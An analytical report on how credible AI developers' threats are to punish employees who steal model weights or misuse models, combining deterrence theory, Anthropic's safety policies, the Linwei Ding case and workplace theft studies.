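# Credibility of AI developers' commitments to punish insiders who steal model weights or misuse models

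## Insiders, model weights and the threat of punishment

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models and holds their weights, the files that make them run. Some of its employees, executives and contractors can reach those files, and others can use the models with fewer restrictions than customers face. The developer can try to deter these insiders from theft and misuse by announcing in advance that offenders will lose their jobs and shares, and may also end up in court. But an insider who expects to escape notice has little reason to fear the penalty, and a developer that has just suffered a theft may find that punishing the thief in public does it more harm than keeping quiet. No study appears to have tested threats of this kind inside AI companies. Most of the evidence comes from deterrence theory, other workplaces and the courts, and only a little comes from the AI industry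 itself.

### What a thief takes

A trained model is in effect one very large file of learned numbers, called weights. The US research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study of AI companies' security on weights because they embody nearly everything expensive about a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the model's architecture, which is the structure into which the numbers fit, and computing power to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

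Nobody can reliably recover stolen model weights, because the thief can copy the file and pass it on. Even if police seize a laptop containing the weights, they cannot establish that it held the last copy. Whoever has the file can also use the model without restriction, because the developer's filters and monitoring run on its own service and are not part of the file. Punishing the thief therefore repairs very little of the damage, and nearly all the value of threatening punishment lies in preventing thefts.

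Misuse means using or altering a model for a purpose the developer forbids, and the person doing it may be authorized to use the system. Unlike in a theft, the weights stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can close the account, read the logs and, if someone has tampered with the model, go back to an earlier version. But misuse is awkward to punish because it often looks like legitimate work, whereas taking the weights home is not part of anyone's job. For example, a researcher who tests whether a model will help design a pathogen may type the same request as a colleague who wants the pathogen.

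### Punishment and denial

An insider is an employee, executive or contractor whose job gives them access to the developer's systems, premises or information. (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also applies the word to AI systems, but dismissal and prison are threats only to people.) A sanction is any penalty that a developer or a court imposes for a breach, from dismissal to a prison sentence. A commitment is an announcement, made before any incident, that a given breach will bring a given sanction. Its credibility is the degree to which insiders expect the developer to carry it out, so a commitment can lack credibility even when the developer fully intends to keep it.

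Deterrence by punishment threatens consequences for an act that remains possible, while denial makes the act harder. When Anthropic tightened its security in August 2026, it cut the number of human and automated accounts that can reach model weights, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Three months later, the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Google makes engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside computers and phones are banned, according to Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise*.

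Unlike punishment, denial works on people who do not fear the penalty, such as a spy who plans to be abroad by the time anyone notices. The developer also has nothing unpleasant to do afterwards. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require the ability to read out the full weights, so a developer can route those uses through interfaces that resist copying. Frontier models' weights run to terabytes, which also makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. But some people must still maintain the systems that hold the weights, and controls cannot fully constrain them, so the threat of punishment has to deter those people.

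Preventing theft and punishing it involve many of the same tools. For example, a developer can use logs to detect a theft in time to stop it, or later as evidence against the thief.

### What developers have promised

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which match a model's dangerous abilities to the protections it needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, sets these out in a table. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of weights, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates. Its strictest provision on insiders applies to models that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams. A developer with such a model should be able to make a strong argument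 that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, together with compartments, controls or monitoring strong enough to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from getting round it.

That provision is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to such recommendations alone. The company itself plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for this. Anthropic also considers it plausible that its models will reach the research-automation threshold as soon as early 2027, so the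 schedule leaves little room for delay.

These are all controls, and Anthropic names no penalty in its recommendations, company plans or governance rules for an employee who steals weights or misuses a model. The nearest thing is a procedure for reports of noncompliance with the policy. The company will investigate and, if it substantiates the report, take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but it doesn't specify what would happen to the insider. Its firmest promises about individual staff limit what the company itself may do. Anthropic undertakes to protect people who report violations from retaliation, and not to impose non-disparagement terms that could impede staff from raising safety concerns in public.

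Anthropic's staff may still face a threat of punishment, because employment contracts and staff handbooks may spell out penalties that a public policy leaves out, and only insiders need to know about them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have their own frameworks, and the lack of sanctions in Anthropic's policy doesn't show whether theirs include any. Still, the most explicit warning on record came from a prosecutor. After a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets, the US Attorney in the case called the verdict a clear message that such theft would not go unpunished, according to *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (The Indian Express, 2026).

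Anthropic used to sort insiders into two groups by their access, although the groups' names suggest skill. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a basic insider had no access to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider had standing access or could request it for a limited time. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders under its ASL-3 standard, the tier of protection for models that pose the weapons risk described above, but it placed sophisticated insiders outside that standard. The promise therefore didn't cover the insiders with the most direct route to the weights, and any protection against them had to come from vetting, trust or fear of the consequences.

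The division also started an argument about who counts as an insider. Anthropic runs Claude in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a corporate espionage team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could extract the weights from machines it physically controls, and that Anthropic had promised to withstand such teams. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic replied that the scenario was out of scope because people with authorised access count as insiders wherever they work, citing the US cybersecurity agency's definition. Habryka thought this reading would increase the number of sophisticated insiders from perhaps 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights.

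Habryka is probably right about ordinary usage, but for punishment, whether someone is called an insider matters less than who employs them. Anthropic can dismiss its own engineer and cancel that engineer's shares. Against a technician at a cloud company, it would have to rely on its contract with the technician's employer and on the courts. Habryka guessed that Anthropic believes a cloud provider would very probably be caught if it attempted such a theft. If so, Anthropic is relying on likely detection to deter theft.

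In February 2026 Anthropic adopted the third version of its policy, which replaces fixed safety levels with arguments for safety at each capability threshold. The recommendation on insiders no longer sorts them by access and explicitly includes those with the most access, but it applies only at or above the research-automation threshold. Below that threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections, which, as defined in 2025, did not cover sophisticated insiders.

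Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, and its board can approve further changes proposed by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin says that version 3 abandoned earlier unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and that a separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. An employee could infer from this history that the company's published promises are not firm. But the history is weak evidence about punishment, since a company that revises its safety thresholds may still be willing to dismiss an employee for theft.

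Version 3.4 uses five security levels from a 2024 RAND study, which rise with the capability of the attacker. Anthropic recommends protection roughly in line with the fourth level for its more dangerous thresholds. Reducing the risk from insiders such as company employees is a key goal of the third level, according to a passage that a participant in the discussion under Habryka's post quotes. The copy-resistant interfaces also belong to that level. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom specialized in insider threats.

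Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what the field should do next. The respondents ranked clear government policies to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important. For insiders, the agenda includes vetting suited to people who handle sensitive AI capabilities. Hardware measures also rank high, with encrypted processing of weights fourth and a tamper-proof module to hold them eighth. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, which may tilt the list towards things a company can sell. Even so, people in this field mostly mean deterring governments when they talk about deterrence.

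### The public record

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of AI risks, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, of a leading model of its time leaking irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both can be true, because weights can leak without anyone breaking in to steal them.

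The insider cases in the news during 2026, some of them years old by then, concern other things. Ding took more than 2,000 pages of documents about chips and the systems that train large models, according to The Indian Express. xAI is suing a former engineer whom it accuses of stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot, Mint reports. In October the US Department of Justice announced charges against an OpenAI employee for intercepting conversations, or trying to (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). When Anthropic delayed its next model at the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision, Mathur reports.

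This record does not show that deterrence has worked, because insiders could have stolen weights without the public learning of it. If, for illustration, insiders had stolen weights five times and each theft had an independent one-in-ten chance of becoming public, the chance that the public would know of none of them is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A victim that discovers a theft may also have reasons not to disclose it.

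Even a true count of zero thefts would be weak evidence that the threat of punishment deters insiders, because so few people are in a position to steal weights. If 100 people at a company can reach the weights, and one in a thousand of them would attempt a theft in any given year without a threat of punishment, the company would see one attempt a decade on average. Developers also keep tightening their controls, so a year without thefts may be due to locked-down accounts and restricted clusters. Isolating the effect of the threat would require comparing places or periods in which the threat differed but the controls did not, and nobody has such data for AI developers.

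A rise in trade-secret lawsuits does not necessarily mean that theft has increased. Plaintiffs filed around 1,500 trade-secret cases in US federal courts in 2025, a fifth more than the year before and the most in at least a decade, according to Lex Machina data reported by Mint. The increase could also reflect better detection or a greater willingness to sue.

### Four links

An alternative is to examine the parts of the threat separately. A sanction reaches an offender only if four conditions hold, and an insider who thinks one of them will fail can discount the other three.

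A developer can punish an insider only if someone notices the breach. The size of the weight files makes their theft easier to detect, and Anthropic's planned central records would help detect misuse as well. Detection also requires staff. OpenAI dismissed some members of the team that guards against insider leaks, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, a second-hand account of a report by The Information.

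The developer then needs proof of who did it and that the act was a breach. The proof required depends on the sanction, since a manager may dismiss someone on evidence that would not persuade a jury. Ding's thefts took place in 2022 and 2023, the first indictment came in March 2024, and the verdict came in January 2026.

Someone at the company, and for criminal penalties someone in a prosecutor's office, must decide to enforce a penalty once the facts are known, despite any embarrassment or expense. A company that promises only "appropriate" action remains free to decide against it.

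Severity is how much a sanction harms the person who suffers it, and the same sanction can harm one person far more than another. Losing company shares might ruin a senior researcher but would not affect a contractor who never held any.

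## How a threatened sanction deters when detection is uncertain

Detection, proof and enforcement must all succeed before a sanction reaches an offender, so their chances multiply. Suppose an insider would gain B from a theft. Let p be the chance of detection, a the chance of proof once someone has detected the theft, e the chance of enforcement once there is proof, and S the cost of the sanction to the offender. The insider refrains if

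B < p × a × e × S

The right-hand side is the expected sanction. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), first published in 1968, gave economists this way of thinking about crime. Becker assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. He used a single probability, the share of offences that end in conviction. Splitting it into three makes it easier to see which part of a threat is weak.

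Becker counts an offender's gain, B, as "monetary plus psychic", so it can include revenge or moral satisfaction. S is the amount of money whose loss would hurt the offender as much as the punishment does. In Becker's formula, convicted offenders keep their gains, so if a court would confiscate the proceeds, that loss belongs in S.

In a hypothetical example, a buyer offers an insider $5 million for a model's weights. The insider would pay $20 million to avoid the announced sanction, and puts the chance of detection at 0.5 and the chance of proof after detection at 0.8. If the insider is sure the developer will punish a proven theft, the expected sanction is 0.5 × 0.8 × $20 million, or $8 million, and the insider refrains. If the insider thinks the developer is as likely to cover up the theft as to punish it, the expected sanction falls to $4 million, which is less than the buyer's offer,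 even though the announced penalty is the same. The theft becomes worthwhile when the insider puts the chance that the developer will punish a proven theft below 0.625.

Most threats combine several sanctions, and each has its own chances of proof and enforcement. Suppose the job and shares account for $6 million of the $20 million, and prison for the other $14 million. The developer can prove enough for dismissal in 90% of detected cases and acts in 90% of those. The evidence is strong enough for a jury in 60% of detected cases, and prosecutors secure a prison sentence in 30% of those. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected sanction is 0.5 × (0.81 × $6 million + 0.18 × $14 million), or about $3.7 million. Prison contributes only about a third of that, although it makes up 70% of the severity.

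### Severity as a cheap substitute for detection

Detection requires spending on staff, logs and investigations, whereas announcing a harsher penalty costs almost nothing. Becker concluded from this that if offenders care only about the expected punishment, a government can cut the chance of conviction, raise the punishment in proportion, and deter just as many people for less money. In the limit, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous punishment. The argument is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin then deters them more than a likelier, milder punishment with the same expected value.

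In the example with certain enforcement, the developer could let the chance of detection fall from 50% to 5% and raise the sanction from $20 million to $200 million. The expected sanction would still be $8 million, and the developer could dismiss most of its monitoring staff.

Becker thought this logic might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts harshly while catching few offenders. But his essay also gives reasons not to take the logic to its limit. Offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Judges have long held that certainty deters better than severity, and Becker's explanation was that offenders tend to like risk.

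Juries may also refuse to convict when the penalty is very high. English law once set the death penalty for many lesser crimes, but courts seldom had it carried out. The probabilities in the formula therefore depend partly on the sanction S. If doubling the sanction halves the chance of enforcement, the expected sanction stays the same. A developer could face this problem if it has promised to ruin anyone who copies weights, and then finds that a well-liked engineer put a file of them on a personal laptop to finish some work at home. Managers who would readily have suspended the engineer may look for a reason to call the copying a misunderstanding if the only alternative is the promised penalty.

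### Where severity runs out

Few employees have $200 million to lose. A fine or damages award can take only what the offender owns, and dismissal can take only the value of the job. What the offender has at stake can also shrink between the theft and its discovery. xAI alleges that its former engineer stole secrets before selling millions of dollars of stock and joining a competitor, Mint reports. A company can cancel shares that an employee has yet to receive, but once the employee has sold them it has to sue for the money. (Holding back part of an insider's pay as a bond would keep more at stake.)

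Prison can punish people who have no money left. Becker counts a prisoner's forgone earnings as part of the punishment, along with the loss of freedom, so a year in prison should be a harsher punishment for a well-paid AI researcher than for someone who earns less. But a person's lifespan limits how much punishment longer sentences can add. Ding, the former Google engineer, faced up to 10 years for each count of trade-secret theft and 15 for each count of economic espionage, according to CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms*. The jury convicted him on seven counts of each. Served consecutively, the maximum terms would total 175 years, most of which could not add to deterrence because no one would live to serve them.

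The later years of a long sentence also count for less when the insider is deciding. Polinsky and Shavell (1999) quantify this effect in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*. If a person discounts the future at 10% a year, doubling a sentence from 5 years to 10 makes it seem only 62% worse, while doubling the chance of serving the 5 years makes the prospect seem 100% worse.

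Discounting limits how much prison can deter. Polinsky and Riskind (2017), in *Deterrence and the Optimal Use of Prison, Parole, and Probation*, point out that even an endless sentence amounts to a finite loss in present terms, equal to the offender's loss from each year in prison divided by the discount rate. For an insider who would pay $2 million to avoid each year in prison, that total is $20 million at a discount rate of 10% and about $6.7 million at 30%. At the 30% rate, multiplying by the example's 0.4 chance of detection and proof gives an expected loss of about $2.7 million, so no sentence of any length would deter a $5 million theft.

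Polinsky and Riskind cite the 30% figure as an estimate for criminals, along with a study in which people with discount rates of 58% or more were significantly more likely to offend. Neither the estimate nor the study concerns AI staff. Engineers who trained for a decade and wait years for their shares are probably more patient than the 30% figure implies, so the 10% calculation is the better guide for them. An insider who is in debt or about to lose the job anyway may not be that patient.

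Delay has a similar effect. In Ding's case, three years and eight months passed between the first copying and the verdict. Discounted at 10% a year, that delay would reduce the $8 million expected sanction to about $5.6 million, which barely deters a $5 million theft. After five years it would be just under $5 million, too little to deter the theft. This favours sanctions that begin soon after the offence. Polinsky and Riskind use this point to explain why prison should come before parole, but it applies equally to dismissal, which a developer can impose within days.

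Longer sentences may also be a poor substitute for detection because much of the harm of prison may come at the start, from the shock and the stigma of having been there. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of someone for whom the first year does 200 units of harm and each later year 10. With a 50% chance of a 10-year sentence, the expected harm is 145. Making the sentence 20% longer raises it to 155, while raising its probability by 20%, to 60%, raises it to 174. The ranking reverses for someone who finds each year harder to bear than the last. If the total harm is the square of the number of years, the expected harm starts at 50 and rises to 72 with a 20% longer sentence, but only to 60 with a 20% higher probability. An engineer whose career would end with the conviction looks more like the first person, but that is a guess about psychology that would have to be tested by measurement,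 since the theory is consistent with either pattern.

### The odds an insider believes

Deterrence depends on the insider's own estimates, which may be badly wrong. If the true chance of detection is 0.5 but the insider believes it is 0.2, the insider expects a sanction of only 0.2 × 0.8 × $20 million, or $3.2 million, and goes ahead with the theft. The developer may well catch the thief, but only after the weights have been stolen. Monitoring that insiders don't know about can catch them without deterring them, while a bluff deters them for as long as they believe it.

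Staff judge the chance of detection partly from known cases, and Ding's is mixed evidence. Ding uploaded the files to a personal cloud account over about eleven months. According to CBS News's account of the indictment, Google uncovered the uploads after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of another company. An employee could reasonably conclude that Google was poor at noticing when files were copied and better at noticing what the employee who copied them did afterwards. Google has since tightened its controls, so that conclusion may be out of date, but an insider could still act on it.

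The chance of being caught also rises with the number of offences. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observed that if each offence carries a chance p of conviction, the chance of at least one conviction after n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A person who misuses a model twenty times, with a 5% chance of being caught each time, has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. At the same odds, someone who copies the weights in a single attempt has only a 5% chance of being caught. Stigler concluded that criminals have a strong incentive to make rare attempts at very large sums, and stealing weights fits that description well. A developer therefore needs a much higher chance of detecting each attempted theft than each instance of habitual misuse.

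### Leaving the offender something to lose

Suppose a developer announces the maximum sanction for anyone who copies weights without permission. An insider copies them anyway, and a foreign company later offers to buy the file. The insider already faces the worst punishment that the developer and the courts can impose, so selling or publishing the file adds nothing to it.

Stigler used the term marginal deterrence for the extra punishment that an extra offence brings. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, the thief might as well take $5,000. Expected penalties therefore have to rise with expected gains, so that a larger crime never leaves the offender better off than a smaller one.

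The formula also gives how much the sanction must increase from one act to the next. Let q be the chance of suffering the sanction, p × a × e, and assume for now that it is the same for every act. To deter an insider who has already committed one act from going further, the extra sanction must exceed the extra gain divided by q. If q is 0.4, each extra dollar of gain requires more than $2.50 of extra sanction. The table applies this to an insider who values a private copy at $1 million, could sell it once for another $4 million, and could make $2 million more from other buyers.

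| Act | Extra gain | Extra sanction must exceed | Total sanction must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights and keeping them | $1 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Selling the copy to one buyer | $4 million | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| Selling it to further buyers | $2 million | $5 million | $17.5 million |

The whole scale fits under the $20 million maximum, but it deters copying less than a flat $20 million sanction would. Under the flat sanction, copying carries an expected sanction of $8 million, so an insider who calculates correctly never starts. Under the graded scale, copying alone carries an expected sanction of only about $1 million, and someone who values a private copy at $2 million will take it. Since nobody can reliably recover weights once they have left, a developer should not set the sanction for copying that low. It should add almost all of the $2.5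 million left under the maximum to that sanction, raising it to nearly $5 million.

Punishing more harmful acts more severely is useful for influencing people whom the threat has already failed to stop, such as an engineer who copied a file on impulse or misjudged the odds of being caught. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts (1992)* likewise argues that sanctions that increase with harm steer undeterred people towards less harmful acts. This result holds only if every act carries the same chance of being caught. If the authorities can set their enforcement effort separately for each act, the best sanctions are equal. Theft of weights is probably closer to the first case, because the sale takes place outside the developer's systems and a single investigation is likely to uncover both the copying and the sale.

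The chance of detection isn't perfectly equal, though, because selling involves other people, who may talk. Ding's appearance before investors led Google to discover his uploads. Even a flat sanction therefore leaves an insider some reason not to go on to sell, but most of that reason disappears if the buyer is discreet.

A developer can also vary its response by choosing which violations to pursue. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) analyzes enforcement when authorities monitor all levels of an activity at the same rate but can prosecute and punish each level differently. It finds that, for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. A single search of a developer's usage logs can likewise turn up both an idle question to a restricted model and an attempt to extract dangerous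 information. If the developer fired people for idle questions, it would have less room to punish extraction attempts more severely.

Some evidence suggests that grading sanctions by the severity of the offence also works in practice. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, combined sentence data on US inmates with measures of maximum punishment and monitoring costs across states over 50 years. They found that steeper sanctions went together with less severe crimes. This association may reflect other differences between states, and it comes from people in prison, who differ from AI researchers in most respects.

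The table ranks acts by the offender's gain, which is the right measure for deterrence but a poor guide to harm. Publishing weights may earn the insider nothing, but it makes the weights available to everyone at once. It belongs at the top of any scale, alongside selling them to several buyers, regardless of what the insider was paid.

### How motive changes the calculation

An insider who wants money is the easiest to deter, because the gain and the sanction can be compared directly and the developer can affect both. Becker notes that better legal income reduces the incentive to offend, and a researcher who could earn several million dollars by moving to a competitor has little reason to risk prison for the same sum. An insider who wants to found a company may expect a gain, B, far above any salary. According to CBS News, Ding was founding an AI company in China and told investors that copying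 and modifying Google's technology would let him build an AI supercomputer. But someone who steals to build a business has to show the results to investors and customers, which raises the chance of detection over time.

For an insider acting from conviction, the benefit B has no obvious limit. Someone who believes that publishing a model would prevent a disaster, or stop one company from becoming too powerful, might value doing so at the equivalent of $50 million. A sanction equivalent to $20 million would not deter that person even if it were certain. Monitoring could still block the upload, but it may add no deterrence, because a person who means to publish openly and take responsibility already expects to be identified. That person may even welcome a trial as a platform, so part of the sanction would add to B. Matching penalties to the seriousness of the act would help more here than making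 them all harsher. If giving documents to a regulator carries little or no penalty and publishing weights carries a heavy one, some people with a grievance will go to the regulator instead.

A state can change almost every part of an insider's calculation by paying them, training them to avoid detection, and offering them somewhere to live afterwards. The Indian Express reports that in late 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai and promised to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". The US Justice Department said Ding intended to benefit entities controlled by the Chinese government. These accounts suggest that he volunteered out of ambition rather than under duress.

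Coercion adds a term to the formula. If refusing would bring a harm C, such as violence against relatives, the insider refrains only if B + C is smaller than the expected sanction. An insider who would give $10 million to keep a parent safe will hand over the weights without payment when the expected sanction is $8 million. A harsher sanction could deter this insider, but it would also strengthen the blackmailer. Once the insider has made a small concession, the blackmailer can threaten to tell the employer, and a harsher policy makes that threat more frightening. A developer worried about coercion therefore has reason to be lenient with insiders who come forward before handing over the weights.

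An insider who can flee abroad may escape the courts even after the developer has proved what they did. Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing around the time of resigning from Google, but the FBI searched Ding's home in early January 2024 and arrested Ding two months later. The OpenAI engineer whom the US Department of Justice charged in October 2026 over a hidden recording device also had a one-way ticket out of the country, according to a court filing reported by Constantin (2026) in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. Prosecutors argued that the engineer had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", and a court ordered continued detention, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. As far as these reports show, the engineer has not been convicted. The two cases are weak evidence of how often flight succeeds,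 because people who get away are less likely to appear in reports of court hearings.

An insider who goes into exile still suffers losses, including a US career and any property left behind. Suppose exile costs the insider $4 million, while staying to face the full sanction costs $20 million. Suppose also that the chance of detection and proof is 0.4, as before, and that enforcement is certain against anyone still in the country. If the developer takes months to notice the theft and the insider has an even chance of having left by then, the expected sanction is 0.4 × (0.5 × $20 million + 0.5 × $4 million), or $4.8 million, and a $5 million theft is still profitable. If the developer notices within a day and the chance of having left is only 10%, the expected sanction rises to about $7.4 million, which deters the theft even though the chance of detection and proof is the same.

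## What workplace studies show about detection and severity

If the formula is roughly right, employees who expect to get caught should steal less, and so should those who expect a harsh penalty. Two American sociologists examined both predictions in a survey published in 1983. They mailed anonymous questionnaires to randomly chosen employees of 16 retailers, 21 hospitals and 10 electronics manufacturers, and 9,175 people (54%) replied. About a third of respondents admitted some kind of theft from their employer during the previous year, most of it petty. The most common offence in shops was misusing the staff discount, and in hospitals it was taking supplies such as bandages.

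Respondents rated how true it was that they would get caught if they took something from their employer. They also said how managers would most likely react to each kind of theft, on a scale from a reward, through inaction, a reprimand and dismissal, to a call to the police. The table shows the share of each group who reported more theft than the average for their industry, calculated from the published counts for 8,957 people.

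| | Expect a milder reaction | Expect a harsher reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt they would get caught | 51% | 39% |
| Think they would get caught | 24% | 15% |

Theft was much more common among employees who thought they wouldn't be caught, whatever penalty they expected. Severity mattered too, but less. The sociologists' statistical model controls for age and sex and uses odds, meaning the number of people who steal heavily divided by the number who don't. Among employees over 25, the odds of heavy theft were 3.5 times as high for those who doubted they would be caught, and 1.9 times as high for those who expected a mild reaction. For employees aged 25 and under, the model implies smaller multiples of 2.6 and 1.4.

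The sociologists suggested that younger employees had less to lose because they earned less, had fewer dependants and could more easily find a comparable job. If so, age is partly a proxy for how much an employee would lose by being dismissed. An AI engineer who could start at a competitor within a month would also have little to fear from dismissal, unless it meant losing a large block of shares.

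The severity question also measured whether people expected the company to enforce its own rules, because one possible answer was that managers would do nothing. Some of the apparent effect of severity is therefore an effect of expected enforcement. This is indirect evidence that credibility matters, although the published figures don't separate the two effects.

The formula multiplies probability by severity, so a harsher penalty should do less to deter people who don't expect to get caught. The survey shows little sign of this. Expecting a harsher reaction was associated with 38% lower odds of heavy theft among people who doubted they would get caught and 44% lower odds among those who thought they would. The sociologists found no significant interaction between the two beliefs. Employees may not multiply probability by severity, or those who doubted they would get caught may still have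 put the risk well above zero.

The survey's main weakness is that it asked about past thefts and present beliefs at the same time. An employee who has stolen for a year without being caught has good reason to think detection is unlikely, so the thefts may have produced the belief. An earlier study in criminology, by Grasmick and Bryjak, had the same problem. It found that people who expected severe punishment reported less crime, provided they also thought punishment was likely, but its data came from a single point in time. Paternoster and Iovanni, in *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Severity*, re-examined that finding with panel data, which follow the same people over time, so researchers can measure beliefs before the conduct those beliefs are supposed to explain.

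### Monitoring in a call centre and in restaurants

A better test is to change the actual chance of detection and watch what employees do. Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002) did this at a company whose call-centre staff raised donations. Workers could report pledges that nobody had made, and the company audited some of the reports. The researchers varied the audit rate, and some workers invented more pledges when it was lower, as Becker would predict. But a substantial proportion did not respond to the audit rate, and whether workers responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

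Employees who don't respond to the audit rate may be honest or may cheat, however closely they are monitored. Only those who cheat threaten a developer, and more monitoring won't deter them. The experiment varied only detection, so it provides no evidence on whether a harsher penalty would have deterred the people whom audits didn't. It also covered only one employer and small fraudulent gains.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied a much larger change in monitoring, though without an experiment. Five American restaurant chains installed software that searched sales records for signs of theft by servers, such as cancelling a bill after the customer paid in cash. Managers received a weekly report naming the suspects. The data cover 392 restaurants between March 2010 and February 2012. The vendor also ran its detection program on records from before each installation, so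 the researchers could see earlier thefts that the managers could not.

Restaurants got the software at different times, apparently because of the installation team's schedule rather than the amount of theft. The study could therefore compare restaurants that had it with restaurants still waiting, while adjusting for lasting differences between restaurants and for changes over time that affected them all. Identifiable theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The estimated reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, although the monthly figures come from partly different groups of restaurants.

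Theft fell because individual workers stole less, not because restaurants replaced dishonest staff. Pierce and colleagues found the same reduction when they tracked individual workers as when they compared whole restaurants, between 5 and 6 cents per hour worked. Their interviews with managers support this. A few managers fired the servers whom the software identified, but most were reluctant to, because training replacements was expensive and the reports implicated a large share of the staff. Many seem instead to have let staff know that the software was running.

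Theft therefore fell even though managers rarely used their harshest sanction. Servers may have expected to be fired, or feared milder consequences, such as losing shifts or having the manager know. Servers with no recorded thefts before the installation gained an average of 2.25 hours of work a week after it, while the hours of those with recorded thefts did not change. The later published version of *Cleaning House* also considers whether staff took the software as a sign of closer general oversight. Longer-run data could help distinguish these explanations, because if servers feared dismissal, the effect should fade as they notice that managers rarely dismiss anyone. The month-by-month estimates stop too early to show whether it does.

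Most identifiable theft continued. Servers with recorded thefts were more likely to leave after the installation, but no more likely to leave in the two weeks after a theft report, which suggests that they left by choice. Pierce and colleagues think that some of them moved to restaurants where stealing was easier, though their estimates of who left vary with the choice of statistical model. Unlike a restaurant, an AI developer benefits from a thief's resignation only if the thief leaves without a copy of the weights.

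The study also measures only the types of theft that the software could recognise, so servers might have switched to stealing food or drink from the storeroom without appearing in the data. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, far more than the measured fall in theft. This could mean that servers worked harder for tips once stealing became risky, or that the software stopped a good deal of theft that it never recorded. The restaurants began ranking servers by productivity at the same time, which could also have raised sales, but bartenders, who were not ranked, showed similar gains.

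### What office workers say they would do

Research on information security studies employees who are more like an AI developer's staff, but it mostly relies on questionnaires. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. People who knew about their employer's security policies, training and computer monitoring expected punishment to be more likely and more severe. Perceived severity reduced the intention to misuse systems more than perceived certainty did, and the influence of both depended on the respondent's morality. However, the survey measured only stated intentions, and respondents could say they would follow the rules without risking anything or turning down a buyer's offer.

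Almost the whole field has the same weakness of relying on self-reports. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, an online appendix to a journal article, lists 53 empirical studies of deterrence among employees from 2000 to 2022, and 49 of them used only self-reports. Two of the other four used only archival data. Glassman and colleagues (2015) compared three ways of filtering personal internet use at work and found that asking employees to confirm a visit to a site reduced personal use more than blocking sites or setting quotas did.

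Hensel and Kacprzak (2021) used archival data from an organisation that punished employees for breaking its internet use policy. Both the punished employees and their unpunished colleagues changed their behaviour, and the change lasted for the remaining three months of data. Among these studies, this is the most direct evidence that carrying out a threat deters the people who see it happen. However, the study had no comparison group, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the result.

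Several researchers have tried to resolve the question by pooling studies. Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, concluded that sanctions affect compliance overall, and that deterrence theory predicts malicious behaviour better than non-malicious behaviour. They had expected this because people who steal software or sabotage a system are more likely to weigh costs and benefits than people who browse the web at work. Sanctions also had more influence in cultures whose members readily accept unequal power or dislike uncertainty.

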